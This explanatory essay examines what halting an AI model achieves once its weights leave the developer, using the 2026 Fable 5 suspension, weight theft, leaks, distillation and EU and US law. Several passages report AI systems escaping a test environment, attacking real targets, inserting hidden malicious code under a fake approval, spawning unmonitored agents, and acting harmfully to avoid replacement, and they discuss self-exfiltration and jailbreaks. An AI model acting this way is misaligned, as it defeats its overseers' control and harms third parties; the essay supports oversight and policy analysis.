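# What a halt can achieve once copies of an AI model are outside its developer's control

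## How a halt works when the developer holds the only copy

A halt is an order or action meant to stop an AI model from running, reaching users or being trained further. A government can order one, or a developer can decide on one alone. A halt is easy to carry out for most of the best-known commercial models, because they sit on machines the developer controls and users reach them over the internet. Once the developer switches off access, nobody can use the model. But someone who has downloaded or stolen a copy can keep running it whatever the developer does. Some researchers also fear that a model could copy itself to machines outside the developer's reach.

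Once copies are outside their control, developers can still retrain later models so that the fault does not recur, and help defenders prepare for misuse of the copies already out. Both remedies take work, whereas a halt only requires developers to stop, which is the argument for giving public overseers authority to require actions of developers as well as prohibit them. How much these remedies have to make up for depends on what a halt achieves, which is easiest to see when only the developer has the model.

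### Weights, copies and holders

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's machines adjust the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. The weights and the architecture (the scheme that fixes how the numbers combine) together make up the entire working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains in a footnote. To run the model, someone loads the weights onto suitable chips and passes an input through the arithmetic, which produces a reply. Anyone who has the file and the hardware can do this today or in five years, without connecting to the developer or getting its permission.

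A copy here means one complete set of a model's weights, wherever it is stored or running. Its holder is whoever decides whether it runs, normally a company or a person. If a model ever copied itself out of its developer's control and kept itself running, the model would be the holder.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its contracted partners run. Users send prompts and get answers but never see the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the weights, and anyone may download them. An exfiltrated copy is one that left the developer's systems without permission, whether people or the model itself took it.

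"The only copy" is a slight simplification. Many copies of a popular hosted model run at once in several data centres, some of which may belong to cloud companies that resell it. The number of copies hardly matters for a halt as long as one decision can stop them all.

Unauthorised access to a model is also different from an unauthorised copy of it. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that in April 2026 outsiders used information from a data breach to reach a restricted model of the developer Anthropic. Such intruders depend on the host's machines, as paying customers do, so the host can shut them out. If they had taken a copy of the weights, they could have run the model on other machines, where the host could not shut them out.

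### What a halt can stop

A halt can apply to running a model, offering it to outside users, or training it further. A developer that stops offering a model may still run it for its own staff. If the developer only stops training it, the weights stay as they are, and customers may notice nothing. Stopping the model from running at all is the most thorough halt, because it also ends internal use, including any automated work the model does inside the company.

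The kind of halt needed depends on the danger. If the worry is that customers will misuse a model, it is enough to stop offering it. If the worry is what the model itself might do on the company's network, closing the public website accomplishes very little, and the developer has to stop running the model. These measures all leave the weights in storage, so the developer can reverse the halt within a day.

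A developer that hosts its model also has more precise controls than withdrawal. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that after release a host can still monitor use and spot odd patterns, limit the number of requests, block users, investigate misuse, improve the safeguards, and retire the model. They say the developer keeps none of these powers over a downloaded copy. The table shows what this loss means in practice.

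| Control | While the developer hosts the model | For a copy someone else holds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Watches traffic and picks out unusual patterns | Ends, since no traffic passes through the developer's machines |
| Limit | Caps how much any one user can ask for | Ends |
| Revoke | Closes one account, or everyone's | Ends |
| Investigate | Goes back through stored records of use | Ends, apart from harm that is visible from outside |
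| Update | Changes the safeguards for all users at once | Becomes an offer, which the holder can ignore |
| Withdraw | Stops offering or running the model | Ends for that copy; the developer can only stop giving out more |

Updating is the only control a developer partly keeps after releasing a model's weights. The developer can publish an improved version, and cautious holders will probably install it, but the holders who worry a government are the least likely to. They can also remove the model's safeguards, which can be done cheaply according to the evidence Toh and Jain review, and pass the altered version on. Toh and Jain add that evaluators who test the original model then learn little about the versions in circulation. With a hosted model, the developer can keep the version people use the same as the version evaluators tested, or at least knows when they differ.

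### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government caused a halt of this kind. No government had previously caused a developer to withdraw a model from general use, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company released Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

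Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 in having several layers of defences. Anthropic had trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It had also added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like harmful cybersecurity work. The classifiers were set to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that somebody who got past them would most likely reach only harmless material at first. Anthropic also kept customer data for 30 days so that it could analyse patterns of misuse after the fact. Only the trained refusals are in the weights. The classifiers and the records depend on Anthropic running the machines, so a stolen copy of the weights would come without them.

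The government trusted the safeguards for about three days. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to sources cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday officials talked with Anthropic for hours and tried to get it to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to take both models down and received no details of the threat.

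Accounts of that day conflict. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or pull the model, and that Amodei declined. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts can be partly true if officials mistook an argument about the bypass's severity for a refusal.

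The written directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It relied on export-control powers, though lawyers dispute whether those powers apply to hosted models. It required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order did not bar American users, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so the company shut off access for everyone. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised two earlier administrations, told Scientific American that the government's real goal had been to block everyone, including Americans.

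The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute. His log, published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), shows a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern, then at 9:59 an error message that recommended an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The error came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, none of whom had to do anything for the halt to work or could have prevented it.

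In the terms set out above, this was a halt on offering. The directive, as reported, did not forbid Anthropic to run the models for its American staff or train them further, and it did not cover the company's other models. It also could not undo answers Fable 5 had already given, such as any that helped a user find a vulnerability between June 9 and June 12. A more troubling leftover would be a model made by distillation, which means training it on another model's answers to a great many questions. Tom's Hardware relays a report by the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might distill it. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

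### Stopping first, correcting afterwards

Restoring access to the models took much longer than stopping it. Anthropic spent the following two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in the report. When this classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Access to the models returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, while the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's platforms on July 1, nineteen days after it went offline, and the cloud companies that resell it restored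 access soon after.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. This is the company's own measurement of one technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist methods nobody has tried yet. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That outside opinion is useful, although it comes to the public through Anthropic.

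The classifier may not be what satisfied the government, although the sequence of events suggests it was. In his announcement, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. The order itself demanded only the stop, and the rest came out of talks in which Anthropic badly wanted its product back.

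For the question of copies, how widely the correction applies matters more than exactly how strong it is. Every request to Fable 5 goes through Anthropic's systems or a contracted partner's, so once the new classifier was in that path, it applied to everyone who came back on July 1. Users could not keep the June 9 version because they had never had a copy of it. A car recall, by contrast, depends on owners bringing their cars in.

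Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Within days, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, users were complaining that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. The complaints are decent evidence that the correction was complete, since users who disliked it could argue with Anthropic or switch to another model but could not opt out.

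Anthropic describes the repair as a new classifier added around the model and mentions no change to the weights of Fable 5. Such a repair is quick because training a small classifier takes far less time than retraining a large model, but it works only where the developer controls how users reach the weights. If a thief had copied the weights of Fable 5 on June 10, the order of June 12 would have cut off everyone else, while the thief could have kept using the model without the new classifier. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, the thief would also have had something close to Mythos 5, though there might have been some trained refusals left to remove.

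### The same results from a model anyone can download

The June dispute involved no such theft, but it did involve other models that could do the same tasks. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight in all, could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

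Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are hosted, so the government could in principle have had them withdrawn in the same way. Kimi models are open-weight. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.7-Code* (2026) says the coding version was released on June 12, the day of the directive, with its weights on the public repository Hugging Face. (Anthropic writes only "Kimi K2.7", so it may have tested a different variant.) If Anthropic's tests are right, then on the evening Fable 5 was withdrawn, anyone with enough hardware could download a model with the ability that had caused the alarm. The halt only stopped customers from using that ability through Fable. The new classifier has the same limit, because requests to a downloaded copy of Kimi don't pass through it.

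Anthropic had a strong interest in this finding, so it matters who agrees. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who runs Luta Security, read the research and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to what it contained. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports her description of the work. She said the researchers had asked three Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 at first refused, and the researchers then used a laborious manual process to turn its output into scripts that test whether a patch works. She regards that as ordinary defensive work. About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter stating that Kimi 2.7 and several other models could do similar code reviews, as Fortune (2026) reported on June 15. Both sources support Anthropic's finding, but each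 has a weakness. Moussouris got the research from Anthropic, and the letter draws on its signatories' general experience of these models and does not report a rerun of Amazon's tests.

The government accepted none of Anthropic's arguments. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities and were not persuaded by the argument about other models, according to a June 18 article in Fortune (2026). An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass had opened the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, which Anthropic flatly denies. Reuters saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, which gave another reason, the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic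 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that the order had rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. S&P Global (2026), which covered the hearing, does not report him saying what the evaluation found.

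Anthropic has the better case on the narrow point that other models can produce what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5. It names the models it tested, and since Kimi's weights are public, anyone who has the Amazon report and the hardware can check that part of the claim. The officials stated a conclusion without giving anything to check. But the narrow point covers only the researchers' results, which were a number of vulnerabilities and one exploit. Nobody in the dispute claimed that Kimi K2.7 equals Mythos 5 in every respect, and Anthropic says no other model is as good as Mythos 5 at this work. If the government was right that the bypass also gave access to abilities that only Mythos 5 had, then for nineteen days the halt blocked access to abilities that no downloadable model could have provided.

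## How copies get out, and who holds them afterwards

The June halt worked because, as far as is publicly known, only Anthropic and its cloud partners had the weights of Fable 5. Weights can get out in three ways. The developer can publish them, somebody can leak or steal them, or the model can copy itself to other machines. Self-copying is so far a fear backed by some laboratory experiments.

The table shows who ends up with the copies in each case. Leaks and thefts have separate rows because a leaker passes the file on, while a thief often has good reason to keep it private. The entries on obedience are judgements about what each kind of holder has to lose.

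| Route | Who holds the copies | How many holders | Are they known? | Would they obey an order to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Anyone who downloaded the file, from universities and companies to criminals | No upper limit; a popular model may have many thousands | Companies that sell services built on the model, usually; private downloaders, mostly not | Established businesses in the country that gives the order probably would; people abroad or in hiding could ignore it |
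| Leak | At first someone with permitted access, then anyone who finds the file | One, then as many as after a release | The people the developer approved, yes; everyone after them, no | As for a release, though cautious companies may avoid a file they have no right to use |
| Theft | A criminal group, a rival company or a foreign state | Usually one, unless the thief sells or publishes the file | Perhaps not; the developer may not even know of the theft | No |
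| Copying by the model | The model itself, on machines it has rented or broken into | One at first, more if it goes on copying | Perhaps not | Presumably not, though the owner of the machines might |

### Deliberate release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a joint assessment by more than 100 experts, calls the release of weights irreversible, because each download is a complete working copy that its holder can upload elsewhere. A hosting site can delete its copy. The report considers this a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can get the file from another site or from someone who kept it.

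The developer also cannot repair copies outside its control, because their holders can ignore an update. Companies that build the model into their own products inherit any flaw in it, and their customers may not know which model they are using.

Downloaders also train the model further for their own purposes and publish the result under a new name, so after a few months a government that wants to stop "the model" faces a family of related files. Researchers have methods for working out which models descend from which, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that mapping the open-weight models thoroughly would take large projects, and that some modifications defeat the techniques for identifying a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists better tools for tracing harmful models as a priority, because prevention alone will not be enough once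 weights are public. Such tools would help a government identify a copy but wouldn't stop anyone from running it.

Most copies of a released model will probably fall out of use as better models appear. This is only slightly reassuring, because a person who wants help with one particular crime can use an older model if it is good enough.

A halt can therefore fully work only before release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restrictions on releasing the most advanced weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to impose them. The decision is hard partly because pre-release tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, a point Zhang takes from the machine-learning professor David Krueger.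 If a government waits for proof of danger, thousands of people may already have the weights by the time it gets that proof.

### Leaks

Meta's first LLaMA model shows how quickly a limited release can become public. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a torrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the files to each other, so there was no central server for Meta to switch off. Meta asked some websites to take copies down, but the files remained easy to find.

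Meta knew which researchers it had approved, but within days it no longer had a complete list of who held copies, because it had no way of knowing who had downloaded the torrent. The licence still applied to the researchers, but people who downloaded the torrent had made no agreement with Meta.

A later leak did much less harm to the developer's plans. In July 2024, a day before Meta was due to publish Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time, users of 4chan and Reddit reported a torrent that appeared to contain it. Meta published the weights the next day as planned. But if the reports were right, a government order that evening to cancel the release would have come too late to contain the weights. Testers, partners and hosting companies may have a copy of a model before its release, and any of these could leak the weights.

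### Theft, and how well developers guard against it

A stolen copy could be more dangerous than a published one, because the best closed models are on average more capable than open-weight models and their developers never prepared them for release. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, thieves also lack the commercial and legal reasons that developers have to deploy a model safely.

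*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND, is the usual standard for assessing this danger. It identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to get its weights and estimates how feasible each would be, according to a summary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It also defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

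| RAND security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Levels 4 and 5 differ largely in how much a state wants the weights. At level 5, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. A halt could itself raise states' interest towards that level, because a government that stops a model as too dangerous also signals to other governments that the model's weights are worth having.

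Developers do not claim to be near level 5. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the protections for its stronger models were meant to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. It excluded states capable of novel attacks on unknown software flaws, and sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

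The company repeated these limits in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the company added that no frontier developer currently meets the bar for stopping nation-states. Anthropic doesn't give its protections a RAND level, but its description is close to level 3, except that it leaves out the most dangerous insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary by an outsider, also puts the leading companies at about level 3. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's framework recommends protections from about level 2 to level 4, depending on what a model can do. AI Lab Watch stresses that these are only recommendations.

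Because the weights of a large model take up several terabytes, Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave sensitive parts of its network. For illustration, a two-terabyte file could leave in under half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A hypothetical cap of 100 megabits per second would extend the transfer to almost two days, giving the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, so a thief who has taken over one person's account cannot reach them with that account alone.

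Some critics think even the modest claims are too generous. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than the data centres of the companies that supply its computing, and that staff at those companies could probably mount an attack Anthropic had promised to withstand. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second depends on the cloud companies' internal controls, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic concedes part of the point in its August report, which says that adding computing from providers with uneven security creates more places to attack.

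According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as of October 2026 the company had built prototypes of its main systems as they would look under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, but it says it cannot guarantee that its security will be effective to any specific level against future attackers. For at least the next several months, then, anyone planning a halt should assume that a capable state could steal the weights if it tried hard enough.

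It is not known whether any state has done so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights has appeared in the news from 2026. The closest case was the intrusion of April 2026. According to the blogger's summary, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody had accessed any weights.

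The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence against theft than it seems, because copying a file leaves the original in place. An intelligence agency that had the weights would want to keep that secret, and a developer that discovered the theft might hesitate to announce it. Two weeks is also a long time for an intrusion to go unnoticed at a company that takes security more seriously than most.

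### Copying by the model itself

To copy itself out, a model would have to reach the file that holds its weights, move several terabytes past the limits on outgoing data, and find machines with enough suitable chips to run on. Defences against human thieves therefore also help here, although a model with broad access to the company's systems may, like an employee, start with far fewer barriers between it and the file.

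AI agents have already escaped from tests, though as far as anyone knows without copying their weights out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped what the company called a highly isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. The Reuters account, carried by TechCentral as *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, describes a break-in but no copying of the model. An agent can attack machines all over the world while its model runs on the developer's servers, and in that case it stops when the developer switches the model off.

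The break-in nevertheless involved one of the skills that self-copying would need, as did tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran in late July with normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. According to the summary of Anthropic's August report, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions on their own against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add hidden malicious code to an open-source project and used a second account to make the change look approved. A model that can get its code onto strangers' computers could try to run copies of itself there, though ordinary computers usually lack the hardware a large model needs.

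Anthropic treats this danger as a real possibility in its February report, which lists both self-exfiltration and what it calls a persistent rogue internal deployment. In such a deployment, the model runs on the developer's own machines, but without permission and outside the usual controls. An order to close the public service would not stop that copy. The developer could still find the machines and turn them off, so the copy would be much easier to stop than one on someone else's hardware.

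Finding it could take a while. The August report says that Anthropic's automated monitoring reviewed only 0.2% of one large category of internal traffic. The cyber incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of the risk all occurred in that category. In another case, an employee's agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off. Automated monitoring covered none of them, and staff noticed only because one agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, which Anthropic thinks was a mistake. A model quietly copying a file would give staff no such obvious sign. Anthropic says new controls would very likely have blocked the agents in this case.

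### Distillation, where nobody takes a file

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can give a rival some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The rival produces a new set of weights, often for a different architecture, which belongs to it from the start.

Distilling a model yields less than stealing a copy. A stolen copy can do everything the original can, including things nobody has yet discovered. A distilled model picks up mainly what the distiller's questions happened to cover, and only as much of that as it can learn. Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them really improves a model on high-risk tasks in coding, hacking or biology.

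To make that harder, Anthropic gives users summaries of the model's reasoning and has a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, paraphrase much of the text Fable 5 writes between using software tools. Anthropic tested the measures by training other models on the altered transcripts. Those models' gains were clearly smaller in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The report describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

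In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese companies of "stealing" through distillation, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. The article, prompted by Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3, a strong model, says nobody outside the company knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

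Closing a hosted model immediately stops a rival from collecting more of its answers to train on, but a halt cannot stop a thief who already has the model file from using it. The halt also has no effect on answers the rival has already collected or on a model trained with them. If the rival then publishes its model's weights, the copies spread as they do after any other release.

Know-how can get out in ways that are even harder to trace. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that the methods behind a model, unlike its weights, can't be isolated in one digital object, and that a short conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. A rival with the methods still has to pay for computing and train a model, which is slow, but an ability can also reappear this way after its first developer has stopped offering it.

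According to the August report, stricter checks on customers and better protection against distillation make it harder to obtain a model without safeguards through those routes, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. This is a reason to improve the security of the weights alongside these defences.

### Keeping or deleting a halted model

Copies of a halted model can still get out if its developer keeps the weights. When Fable 5 went offline, its weights presumably stayed where they were, and they were just as useful to a thief as before. Only deleting every copy eliminates this risk.

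By contrast, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) makes a general promise to keep the weights of every model the company has released publicly, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gives is safety. In tests, some Claude models facing replacement, with no other recourse, took harmful actions to avoid it, and a model that expects its weights to survive may have less cause to do so. The company also mentions users who value particular models, researchers who need old models for comparison, and the possibility that the models' own welfare matters. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

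The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts that these reasons add up to a considerable case, but thinks the promise leaves out an important situation. Suppose a model has been in use for some months when somebody discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. He considers this plausible because tests before release are unreliable, and a capable model might hide what it can do. The developer would then have to shut the model down very quickly. If the developer kept the weights, someone could steal them later, or the model or a related one could copy them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and therefore shouldn't have made it.

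He also rejects the argument from the models' behaviour. If people must adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI system into doing something dangerous, he argues, they should never have built and deployed that system. This may well be right as a principle for the next model. It is less useful to a developer that has already deployed such a system, and that may prefer to make a promise that demands little rather than accept a greater risk of sabotage.

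On theft, Häggström's argument is sound, but how much follows from it depends on how the developer stores the file. A stored model that nobody is running cannot copy itself out. The remaining danger comes from people and from other models that are running, and both need access to the file. A reader of Häggström's essay suggested keeping the weights of such a model in a secure facility with no network connection, letting safety researchers study it there for a while, and setting a date for permanent deletion. That would remove most of the risk, although insiders could still carry the weights out. Until the deletion date, it would also be compatible with Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights, which doesn't require keeping them on connected machines.

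Deletion also can't be reversed if it turns out to be a mistake. The dispute over Fable 5 was about whether a bypass was dangerous, and within three weeks the government had lifted its controls. If Anthropic had deleted the weights on June 12, it would have had to retrain the model from scratch. Immediate deletion therefore makes sense only when the danger is extreme and well established, and the developer has good reason to think that no copy has left its control. If a thief already has the weights, deleting the developer's copy doesn't stop the thief from using them, and defenders lose the model they need to study.

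## Legal orders to stop, and whom they bind

An order to stop a model has to name someone who must obey it. European and American lawmakers have mostly named the developer, which makes sense while the developer holds the only copy. Once other people have copies, the effect of a power to order a stop depends on its exact wording and on whether it binds anyone besides the developer.

### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

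The European Union's AI Act explicitly empowers the European Commission to stop general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into products. *Article 93*, reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where necessary and appropriate. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

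A provider that fails to comply with a request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) gives August 2, 2026 as the start date of the Commission's enforcement powers. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. In the dispute over Fable 5, by contrast, the American government stopped the model before negotiating.

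The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, it may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 allows the Commission to demand mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for withdrawal or recall, so on a literal reading these harsher measures are easier to order. In practice, the Commission would probably need comparable evidence to show that they were "necessary and appropriate".

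Restricting the supply of a model is the simplest of the three measures. The Act's definition of "making available on the market", which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* shows beside the text, includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity, so it covers a company that gives weights away to attract customers. The company could comply within minutes by closing its download page to Europeans. This would stop new downloads from that page but wouldn't affect copies already downloaded.

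Withdrawal and recall are harder to apply, because the Act defines them only for AI systems (finished products), not for the models inside them. Withdrawal is any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure aiming to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers (those who use it in their work) have received it. Article 93 uses both words for models without redefining them, so a reader has to apply the system definitions by analogy.

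No form of recall works on a downloaded file. A holder who "returns" the file still has it. Only the holder can decide to take it out of service. The provider has no connection to the holder's machine, so it can't disable the file.

However, both definitions concern measures *aiming* at a result, so the provider of an open-weight model could presumably meet its legal duty without achieving that result. It could delete its own copies from public sites, ask other sites to do the same, end the licence, and tell the business users it knows about to stop. Most companies with lawyers would comply. A private downloader might never hear of the recall and, under Article 93, would have no duty to act on it.

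The Commission could direct orders to only a few of the people who download a model. Someone who retrains a downloaded model heavily enough becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at about a third of the computing used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most altered versions have no provider of their own. National market authorities can, however, order a company that sells or uses a non-compliant AI system to withdraw it. Such an order could make a bank stop using a product built on a downloaded model, if the authority found out that the product contained the model.

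### California's definition of a full shutdown

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required that, before training a model, developers have a way to shut it down promptly. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It defined a "full shutdown" as ending the model's training and the operation of any copies and derivatives the developer controlled.

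That last condition mattered because the bill counted unmodified copies and lightly retrained versions as derivatives. Without it, a developer would have needed a switch for every downloaded copy, which is how open-source developers had read earlier wording. Nobody who publishes weights can build such a switch, so the duty would in effect have banned the publication of any model large enough to fall under the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted amendments that limited the duty to copies within the developer's control.

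The drafters instead tried to deal with released copies before release. The bill would have barred developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers, but only those using enough computing power to train a model of the covered size, which is much more than running a downloaded copy takes.

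Newsom objected instead that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. California's later law on frontier models, SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no shutdown duty. SB 1047 is still a useful example of drafting because it explicitly states a limit that Article 93 leaves the reader to work out.

### Export controls on access and on weights

The US government had no statute like Article 93 to use against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it used export law. The letter of June 12 barred Anthropic from exporting, re-exporting or transferring the two models without a licence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The easing two weeks later waived the licence requirement for named organisations, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos,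 But Major Questions Remain*.

The government used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for something. The Harvard Law Review essay on the case finds that the letter's restrictions poorly fit the rule it cited. The rule concerns military-intelligence users from a particular set of countries, but the letter restricted every foreign national. The letter also didn't explain what military use the models made possible.

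A more basic question is whether answering a prompt exports anything. A company called Legion Legaltech raised this question in court on June 23. Under the rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. But Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not yet a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing, which access to Fable closely resembles, as a service that the rules do not cover. Commerce might argue that access amounts to release because a user can distill the model from its replies. The essay's counterargument is that the rules exclude compiled code from this kind of export, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

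According to the same essay, handing over the weights themselves probably does count as a release. The government's legal case is therefore weakest for access to a hosted model, even though a halt works almost perfectly there. Its case is strongest for weights, but a halt on those works only until they get out.

American export law generally does not apply to published technology and software, including model weights. The government kept to that principle even when it set out to control weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the Biden administration's last week, covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but excluded published ones (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025). *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay, objects that this left most open-source development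 outside the system.

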